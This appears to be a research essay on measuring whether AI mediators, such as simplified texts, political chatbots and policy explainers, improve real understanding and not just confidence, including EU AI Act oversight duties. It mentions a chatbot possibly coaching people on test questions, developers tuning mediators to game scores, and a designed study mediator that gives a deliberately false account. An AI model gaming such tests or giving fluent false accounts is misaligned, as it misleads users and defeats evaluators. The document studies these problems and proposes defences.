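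The researchers recruited 4,563 people and gave each person short texts from one of six subjects, excluding anyone educated in that subject. The 31 texts included housing documents and contracts for law, and passages on tax and employment for finance. People read the original, the AI-simplified version or both, and then answered two five-option multiple-choice questions on each text. Only half the groups could look back at the text while answering. The researchers wrote the questions from the original texts without seeing the simplified ones, so the AI's wording could not influence the answer key.

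When people could look back at the text, those who had read the originals got 44.3 per cent of the questions right and those who had read the simplified versions got 48.2 per cent. The gain of 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3) means about 7 per cent fewer errors (3.9 ÷ 55.7), but readers of the simplified versions still got more than half of the questions wrong.

| Subject | Texts | Gain from simplification (points) |
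|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research articles | 5 | 14.6 |
| Finance | 7 | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 3.8 |
| Law | 5 | 3.5 |
| All six subjects | 31 | 3.9 |

The other two subjects, biology and literature, must have pulled the average down. If every answer counts equally, people scored about 2 points lower in those subjects with the simplified texts than with the originals. Most of the overall gain came from the biomedical articles. Without them, the gain would have been only about 2 points.

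Guidroz and colleagues call the 3.5-point gain on law texts significant, but the evidence for it is weak. The law texts had about as many readers and questions as the biomedical articles, where the confidence interval ran from 8.7 to 20.6 points. If the margin for law was also about 6 points either way, a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

People who could not look back at the text scored up to about 9 points lower, whichever version they had read, but simplification still raised scores by about 4 points. This is evidence that readers retained what they had understood, though only over the short time between reading and answering.

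The question with the largest gain, 38 points, asked what happens to the lungs in people with a particular disease. The original text mentioned "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", which the simplified text explained as widespread scarring, and the correct answer was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. Readers probably gained mainly by learning what the term meant. Simplification could make a lease full of unfamiliar terms clearer in the same way. But much of the difficulty in a legal document may come from how one clause limits another, and short excerpts are a poor test of that. The researchers had shortened the texts after a pilot study suggested that long ones turned the task into a search for the right passage.

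Simplification also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 points on a five-point scale and made the task feel easier by 0.33 points. Confidence rose significantly in most subjects, including biology and literature, where simplification does not seem to have improved people's answers. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that rising confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. The scale did not use percentages, so it cannot be used to calculate a calibration gap.

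### Learning about politics from a chatbot

Unlike a simplified text, a chatbot lets people choose what to ask. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the UK for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They found that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

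The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. Participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two randomly chosen political topics, and the researchers measured their beliefs before and after on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The AI Security Institute, the UK government body where most of the researchers work, reports that people came to agree more with true statements and less with false ones. The improvement was nearly identical for the chatbot and the search engine on all four issues in the trials. It also held when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

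Random assignment makes this good evidence that chatbots did not leave people worse informed than a search engine would have. Beliefs also changed more on the topics people had researched than on the others, so the gain does not come only from answering the same questions twice. The measure is narrow, though. Someone whose agreement with a true statement about housing policy moves from 4 to 6 knows more about that statement, but might still be unable to say how the policy applies to her.

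Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, scored knowledge and confidence separately. They analysed 397 conversations that 152 people had with a chatbot about politics in the United States and India, on issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment. Before and after talking to the chatbot, participants answered the same multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in their understanding of the issue. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and used a set of news articles. It was instructed to guide people through the questions without directly giving them the answers.

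When explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's replies, people's confidence rose more (z = 4.58), but that share was not significantly linked overall to how much their knowledge improved (z = −1.64, p = .10). Furniturewala and colleagues also estimated an indirect link through people's mental engagement, which they judged from words that express reasoning or uncertainty, and found it significant but negative (z = −2.25). Taken at face value, more explanation went with smaller knowledge gains through engagement, although the researchers describe engagement as the way explanations contribute to learning.

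Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge for people who used many reflective words, such as "realise" and "understand", and for those who felt able to understand politics. For other people, conversation length was not significantly associated with these gains. All these results are associations, because the researchers did not vary how much the chatbot explained.

Every group in the study had a chatbot, so the study cannot show how much of any gain came from the conversation. The chatbot also had the test questions and could steer people towards them, so a higher score may reflect coaching on those questions more than a better grasp of the issue. One sample question asked when four environmental groups had endorsed President Biden's re-election. A person could learn the answer without learning anything more about how the government controls air pollution.

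### Agreeing to a policy without understanding it

Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested whether different ways of presenting a privacy policy could help people understand the legal text before clicking "I agree". The experiment did not involve an AI mediator, but unlike the studies of simplified texts and political chatbots, it connected a scored test with a decision.

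The participants were 293 parents of children aged three to eight, who imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app. All of them had to scroll through the full privacy policy, and some also saw highlighting, short plain-language explanations or a recap on slides. Timed versions kept them on each page or slide for at least five seconds. The parents then answered six questions without looking back at the policy. Demonstrating comprehension required a score of at least 80 per cent, which meant five correct answers.

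With three of the formats, everyone took the quiz once and could then consent whatever their score. With the other three, parents who failed saw which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and took the quiz again. They could consent only if they passed.

| Format of the policy | Parents | Had to pass to consent | Average score, first attempt | Passed first time | Retakers who passed |
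|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46 | No | 52% | 17.4% | – |
| Highlighting | 47 | No | 54% | 19.1% | – |
| Highlighting, in timed sections | 49 | No | 63% | 30.6% | – |
| Highlighting and explanations | 48 | Yes | 54% | 20.8% | 18.4% |
| Highlighting and explanations, in timed sections | 55 | Yes | 52% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 48 | Yes | 60% | 41.7% | 21.4% |

The slides had the highest pass rate at the first attempt, perhaps because these parents met the key terms twice. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, the slides were significantly better only than the timed sections with explanations, and not than plain text. Plain-language explanations beside the policy did little to raise first-attempt scores. Parents spent a median of 10 seconds on the plain policy and 55 seconds on the version with highlighting and timed sections. Many in the plain-text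 group can therefore hardly have read the policy.

Of the 113 parents who took the quiz again, 75 improved their score but only 29 passed. Since the parents knew which of their answers were wrong, some of the improvement may have come from picking another option.

Where everyone was free to consent, 31 of the 32 parents who had passed the quiz did so (96.9 per cent), as did 107 of the 110 who had failed (97.3 per cent). A company could not have used consents to tell who understood the policy, and agreement measures have the same weakness. Agreeing may have seemed harmless because the app was only part of an experiment, and parents who understood the policy may have found it acceptable.

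Self-report was not much better as a measure of understanding. At the end of the study, 85.4 per cent of parents agreed that they understood the app's privacy terms, but only 70 of the 293 had passed the quiz on their first attempt, and 99 had passed within two attempts. The comparison is slightly unfair, because by then the parents who took the quiz only once had seen the correct answers and may have learned from them.

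Ma and colleagues support a standard called demonstrably informed consent, under which whoever asks for consent must be able to show that the person understood the important terms. They note that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to prove that people consented but not that they understood specific terms. A short quiz could provide some of the missing evidence. The researchers stress that they chose the 80 per cent threshold for this study and that it is not a legal standard. Such a quiz would also burden some people. About 44 per cent of parents in one of the groups with a retake said the process felt like a burden, compared with 17 per cent in the plain-text group.

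### Reports of learning without a test

Some studies of AI help with politics have no correct answers to score people against. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) tested a voting-advice chatbot with 331 people in Germany in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Voting-advice tools compare a person's views with the parties' positions. This chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, first answered open questions, then asked for the person's views on ten policy statements and ranked the parties.

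The median usability score was 84 out of 100. When people were asked whether they had gained more understanding of the political landscape, the median answer was 5 out of 7. In ten follow-up interviews, people praised the simple language and the chance to ask what a term meant.

The study had no knowledge test or comparison group, so the ratings could reflect learning, a pleasant conversation or both. People with a positive attitude to AI had 3.12 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge than people with a negative attitude. They may have learned more, but they may also rate any chatbot more generously. Zhu and colleagues write that the chatbot left people with less education better informed than those with an advanced degree, but their only evidence is that the less educated group reported learning more.

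The chatbot did not consult party documents, and the researchers warned participants afterwards that its answers might contain misinformation. Nine of the ten interviewees wanted the chatbot to give references.

AI-Voyager, a system for exploring laws and policies on AI, gives each factual statement a citation that opens the source passage. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 to use the system to understand two pieces of legislation: a New York law on automated hiring tools in public bodies and a North Carolina bill on chatbots that handle health information. Hardly any of the participants already knew either one.

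Participants read each bill alone for three minutes and then explored it with the AI for nine. Next, the researchers hid the AI and gave participants seven minutes to answer five questions aloud, on topics such as the bill's purpose, its provisions and what they would change. This is a good way to measure retained understanding, but the researchers sorted the answers by theme and did not score them for accuracy. They did check what the AI told participants about each bill's subject against the bill itself.

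The citations made some people trust the AI more, but few used them to check its answers. One participant described them as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources" and then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." Readers who don't open a citation are just as reassured by it when the passage does not support the claim. Researchers could measure this with an error-finding test in which some citations lead to the wrong passage. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the cited passage next to each claim to make checking easier.

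### Questions about a text and questions about an institution

These experiments mostly score people on the contents of a document or the truth of a political claim, and rarely on what an institution does, which matters to anyone who has to deal with a public office.

Suppose a council's rules give tenants 21 days to ask for a review of a housing decision, and let officials accept a late request for good reason. Most readers of a simplified version could say how many days a tenant has, but that only tests whether they understand the text. To test whether they understand how the council acts, a question could ask what happens to a tenant who applies on day 30, after a stay in hospital. The rules don't settle this, so the answer key would have to come from the council's decisions on earlier late requests. An AI that only simplifies the rules could not help the tenant predict the outcome.

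The privacy quiz comes closer to testing knowledge of behaviour, because a privacy policy describes what a company may do with people's data. A parent with full marks would know what the company has said it will do, but not whether it keeps to the policy.

Even when the rules settle every case, knowing the text may not be enough, as Gonczarowski and colleagues found with deferred acceptance.

Participants in the AI-Voyager study raised questions about institutions when the researchers asked what they would change or clarify. One pointed out that the chatbot bill provided for licences without explaining how licensing would work. Another found nothing in the hiring law to make sure that anyone followed it. A third asked what would happen to people's information after the 60 days for which the chatbot bill required companies to keep it.

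These are sensible questions, but the text sometimes doesn't answer them. A scored version of the study could have given people credit for recognising this, as Xuan and colleagues did with questions that an explanation could not answer. The participant who asked about the 60 days had followed a question that the AI suggested, so the test would also need to check whether people can spot such gaps unprompted.

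## How to test understanding of a whole institution

In most experiments so far, researchers studied one system and knew what it would do in every case. Testing people's understanding of a council or a tax office is harder, partly because two officials may decide the same case differently, which leaves no single right answer.

The rules may also change while people are still learning them, so an answer key for a benefits office needs a date. An examiner working from last year's rules would mark an up-to-date answer wrong.

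Several systems often contribute to one outcome. Suppose a council's benefits system suspends payments when a tenant returns a form late. Its rent system then records arrears, and its housing system refuses a transfer to anyone who owes at least four weeks' rent. When a tenant asks an AI mediator why the council refused her transfer, it tells her that she is in arrears. This is true and would let her predict the housing system's decisions. But the mediator doesn't tell her that the arrears came from the suspension, which she could ask the council to reverse.

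The council's staff may not see the connection either. Benefits officers know about suspensions, the rent team knows about arrears and housing officers know about transfers. They could all get full marks on tests of their own systems while nobody could explain the whole refusal. They might also fail individual tests on the whole council but be able to trace the refusal together in ten minutes. To measure this shared understanding, an examiner has to give a team the tenant's file and see whether they find the cause and correct it.

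### Where an answer key could come from

For a system with fixed rules, the published rules or code can supply the answer key, as they do for deferred acceptance, but they may be incomplete. The French tax authority released the code for its income tax calculation in 2016. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021) still had to reverse-engineer how the authority's system worked for *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, and they checked their version against the authority's private test cases. Published rules also omit decisions left to officials, and they don't show whether an office follows the rules.

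An examiner with access to a working system can test it with made-up cases. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of a model that Rotterdam had used to score people on benefits for their supposed risk of fraud. The journalists had obtained the model, so they could change one characteristic of a person, keep the rest the same and see how the score changed. The same method would produce an answer key for a counterfactual test, but the key would cover only the score, not what investigators did after they received a person's name.

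Where people make the decisions, the examiner can test participants on past decisions they have not seen, or on decisions that nobody has made yet. Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, asked legal experts to predict the US Supreme Court's rulings in its 2002 term before the Court announced them. In 59 per cent of cases, the experts correctly predicted whether the Court would uphold the lower court's decision. A statistical model that used six general facts about each case was right in 75 per cent.

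The result is a warning about specialists, who may know the law well and still predict a court poorly. It also shows how little a high prediction score may say about grasp of the reasons, since the model contained no legal argument. Recorded decisions have other limits as a key:

- Each case happened once, so the records do not show what the office would have done if a fact had been different.
- Rare situations may have left few decisions or none.
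- The records include the office's mistakes, so they cannot be the key for an error-finding test.
- An AI mediator may have met published decisions in its training data, so decisions from after its training are safer.

Outsiders sometimes have to work out a system's behaviour without seeing inside it. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency would not disclose how it chose benefit applicants for fraud checks. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on outcomes and found that the system disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. An analysis like this can supply answers to questions about groups, such as who is more likely to face a check, but not about what the system would do with a particular applicant, because many different rules could produce the same pattern.

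Finally, the examiner can build a simulated institution and plant faults in it, as Verheyden and colleagues did with a single job-matching system. A simulated council would link several systems, and the examiner could also change a rule halfway through to see who notices. The examiner would know every correct answer in the simulation, but people might do well there and then struggle with a real council, which may have faults that no designer thought of planting.

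A simulation is the best place to compare kinds of help, because the examiner controls everything in it. The examiner can then use recorded decisions from a real office to check whether the results hold there.

### A study with a false account

An accurate AI mediator may raise both people's comprehension and their confidence, so the examiner cannot tell whether people became confident because they understood or because they heard a fluent explanation. The two-by-two design described earlier has this limitation because its mediator is always accurate. Adding a group whose mediator gives a fluent but false account solves the problem, because that account should raise the group's confidence without raising its comprehension.

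Suppose the invented council makes an exception to its rule on transfers. It ignores arrears that a benefit suspension caused, provided that the tenant has asked for a review of the suspension. Every participant gets the same leaflet on the council's rules and a file of 12 past decisions, two of which depend on the exception. The examiner then assigns people at random to one of three groups:

- People in one group have no AI and learn from the leaflet and the file.
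- A second group can also question an accurate AI mediator.
- A third group can question a mediator that is identical except that it denies the exception. It says that four weeks' arrears always lead to a refusal, whatever caused them.

The two decisions in the file contradict the false account, so an attentive person can notice the problem. Without them, the study would only measure whether people believe claims they can't check.

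A week later, everyone predicts the council's decisions on 20 new cases without AI and gives a percentage confidence in each prediction. They then do the same for 20 similar cases with AI. People who learned with a mediator use the same mediator again, and those who learned without AI use the accurate mediator. The test without AI has to come first, because people could otherwise learn the rule from the mediator while using it.

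Ten cases in each set are common ones with no suspension, and ten are rare ones in which a suspension caused the arrears. The council grants the transfer in the seven rare cases where the tenant has asked for a review and refuses it in the three where she has not. Someone who knows the exception gets all ten rare cases right, someone who guesses gets about five, and someone who believes the false account gets three. The true and false accounts lead to the same answers on the common cases, so the examiner has to report scores for common and rare cases separately.

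The table compares the mediator groups with the group that learned without AI. Its entries refer to the test taken without AI unless they mention the AI.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The accurate-mediator group gets more common and rare cases right, and its confidence rises by a similar amount | The mediator restored comprehension |
| The accurate-mediator group gets more common cases right but no more rare ones | People learned the usual rule and missed the exception |
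| The accurate-mediator group did better while learning and does better with the AI than its members do alone, but no better than the no-AI group without it | The mediator helps while it is there, and people retain little |
| The accurate-mediator group is more confident but no more accurate, with or without the AI | The mediator restored only confidence |
| The false-account group gets fewer rare cases right and is as confident as the accurate-mediator group | Confidence comes from having an explanation, whether or not it is true |
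| The false-account group matches the no-AI group on rare cases and is less confident than the accurate-mediator group | People noticed that the past decisions contradicted the mediator |
| All three groups have similar accuracy and confidence | The leaflet and file were enough, or the study was too small or the test too hard to show a difference |

Suppose the groups, in the order listed, get 50, 52 and 32 per cent of the rare cases right, and their average confidence is 55, 80 and 80 per cent. The calibration gaps are then 5, 28 and 48 points. In a survey of confidence, the last two groups' mediators would look equally successful, although the second group's mediator taught people almost nothing about the exception and the third's misled them.

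The council in such a study should be fictional, and the researchers should tell participants afterwards which account was false. Someone who left believing a false account of a real council might not ask for a review.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose the examiner wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 55 to 65 per cent, and each person answers one question. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

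n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 0.55 and 0.65. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent significance level, which limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that does. This gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 370

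Three groups would need about 1,100 people in total. If the examiner compares both mediator groups with the no-AI group and uses a stricter 2.5 per cent significance level for each comparison, the total rises to about 1,350, or 450 per group.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Let m be the number of questions and ρ the correlation between one person's answers:

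people needed = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

With ten rare cases per person and a correlation of 0.2, the examiner needs about 104 people per group (370 × 0.28). With 100 cases per person, the examiner would still need about 77, and adding more cases can never reduce that below 74 (370 × 0.2). Beyond ten or twenty cases per person, recruiting more people helps more than asking more questions.

A smaller benefit is much harder to detect. If a mediator added only the 3.9 points that simplified texts added in the Google experiment, the study would need about 2,500 people per group, each answering one question. Finding no difference with 50 people per group is therefore weak evidence that the mediator doesn't work.

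### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. *Article 14* of the Act requires that overseers be enabled "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as appropriate and proportionate. The 2021 proposal had used the words "fully understand". An early attempt to make the proposal practical, *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), suggested that a system's engineers should be able to describe accurately what it can and cannot do. This is close to a test, but it would test the people who built the system rather than those who oversee it.

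Article 14 lists several abilities, and a performance test could check each of them.

| What overseers must be enabled to do | A test that could check it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies | Find planted faults among correct outputs |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Decide cases in which some of the advice is wrong, scored by how much wrong advice they accept |
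| Interpret the output correctly | Say what an output shows, including when the right response is "cannot tell" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Carry out a drill on a copy of the system |

Article 14 does not require any of these tests or set a pass mark. It governs how providers supply the system, so a provider could point to a clear manual and a good display without showing that any overseer had understood them. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

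These duties do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a hand-written formula like the invented lender's would probably fall outside Article 14, even if its overseers understood it badly.

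Official guidance has not filled the gap. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk. Guidance on how to comply is to follow. The classification guidelines were still not final in November 2026, according to Legal 500.

A technical standard could set a test instead. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for one on human oversight. Its *General FAQ* explains that some standards bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume a provider who follows the standard has met the corresponding legal requirement. The German standards body DIN published the draft in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its contents list has headings for testing for automation bias (the tendency to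 over-rely on a system), for training material and for the competence of people who review biometric identifications. No heading mentions a test of whether overseers understand the system, although a clause under another heading could require one. The draft could also change, since DIN invited public comments until 7 October 2026. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance to organisations of all types.

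A test for automation bias would be a clear improvement because it measures how overseers respond to wrong outputs. It would not show understanding by itself. It would also have to count false alarms, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything.

The Act's rules on AI literacy, which cover staff who use any AI system, are weaker still. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (quoted in *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur). The earlier wording called for a sufficient level, but even then the Spanish AI agency AESIA advised that employers had no duty to measure what their employees knew. The think tank interface argues that the knowledge staff need should depend on their role and must be measurable. It found no published evidence that any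 AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires.

People affected by a decision have a different protection. In case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice required that they receive an explanation, but this also involves no test of understanding.

An organisation may have only a handful of overseers to test, too few for the sample sizes above, so it would have to give each person many cases. A score of 65 per cent on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the test could identify an overseer who is guessing only if the others do much better. Planted faults give more information per case, because if an overseer misses the same kind of fault every time, the organisation knows what further training should cover.

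### Is it worth the trouble?

A simulated council and several hundred participants cost far more than a satisfaction question on a form, but an office does not need to repeat the whole study each time it updates its mediator. It could run the full comparison once, then after each update ask a small random sample of users to predict three or four decisions on rare cases. A cheap test should start with rare cases because surveys are most misleading there and wrong beliefs do the most damage. The office would still have to write an answer key, but it needs a record of how it decides unusual cases anyway if it wants its officials to be consistent.

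Developers might also tune a mediator to raise test scores. A mediator that had access to the questions could coach people on them, as the political chatbot studied by Furniturewala and colleagues may have done. Keeping the questions secret helps for a while. With a simulation or published rules, the examiner can generate fresh cases for every participant, so the mediator can only coach people by teaching them the rule, which is its purpose. Coaching does more harm when the answer key consists of a few dozen recorded decisions. A developer could also learn which kinds of rule the examiner tends to test and neglect the others, so the examiner should vary the kinds tested from time to time.

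The hardest objection to answer is that most people do not need to understand institutions, as long as a few specialists do. The journalists who analysed the Rotterdam model did more to expose its behaviour than thousands of claimants could have by studying their own letters. People rely on specialists for medicines and bridges without much trouble. On this view, an examiner should test auditors, welfare advisers and reporters rather than tenants.

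Specialists are better placed to find a flaw that affects thousands of people, because it shows up only across many cases, but they can find an error in one tenant's file only if somebody brings them the file. Suppose an office makes 50,000 decisions a year and 1,000 of them are wrong. Ten advisers can each check 20 a week for 46 weeks, 9,200 in total. If claimants cannot tell a wrong decision from a right one, the files that reach the advisers are no better than a random sample and contain about 184 of the 1,000 errors.

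Now suppose claimants understand enough to question half of the wrong decisions and only 5 per cent of the right ones. They bring 500 wrong decisions and 2,450 right ones, which the advisers can check in a third of the time. The advisers correct 500 errors instead of 184, and no claimant needs to understand the whole office. If a mediator made claimants feel informed without improving their judgement, the advisers would still have only the random sample, or fewer files if satisfied people stopped asking for help.

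Tests should therefore cover both the specialists and the connection between them and everyone else. An examiner could give volunteers acting as claimants fictional decision letters, some of them wrong, and let them use a mediator and then visit a real advice centre that has agreed to take part. The examiner would measure the share of wrong decisions that somebody corrects, and separately count the right decisions that somebody reopens. Few errors reaching the advisers would point to a problem with the claimants or their mediator, while errors that reach the advisers but go uncorrected would point to a problem with the advisers.
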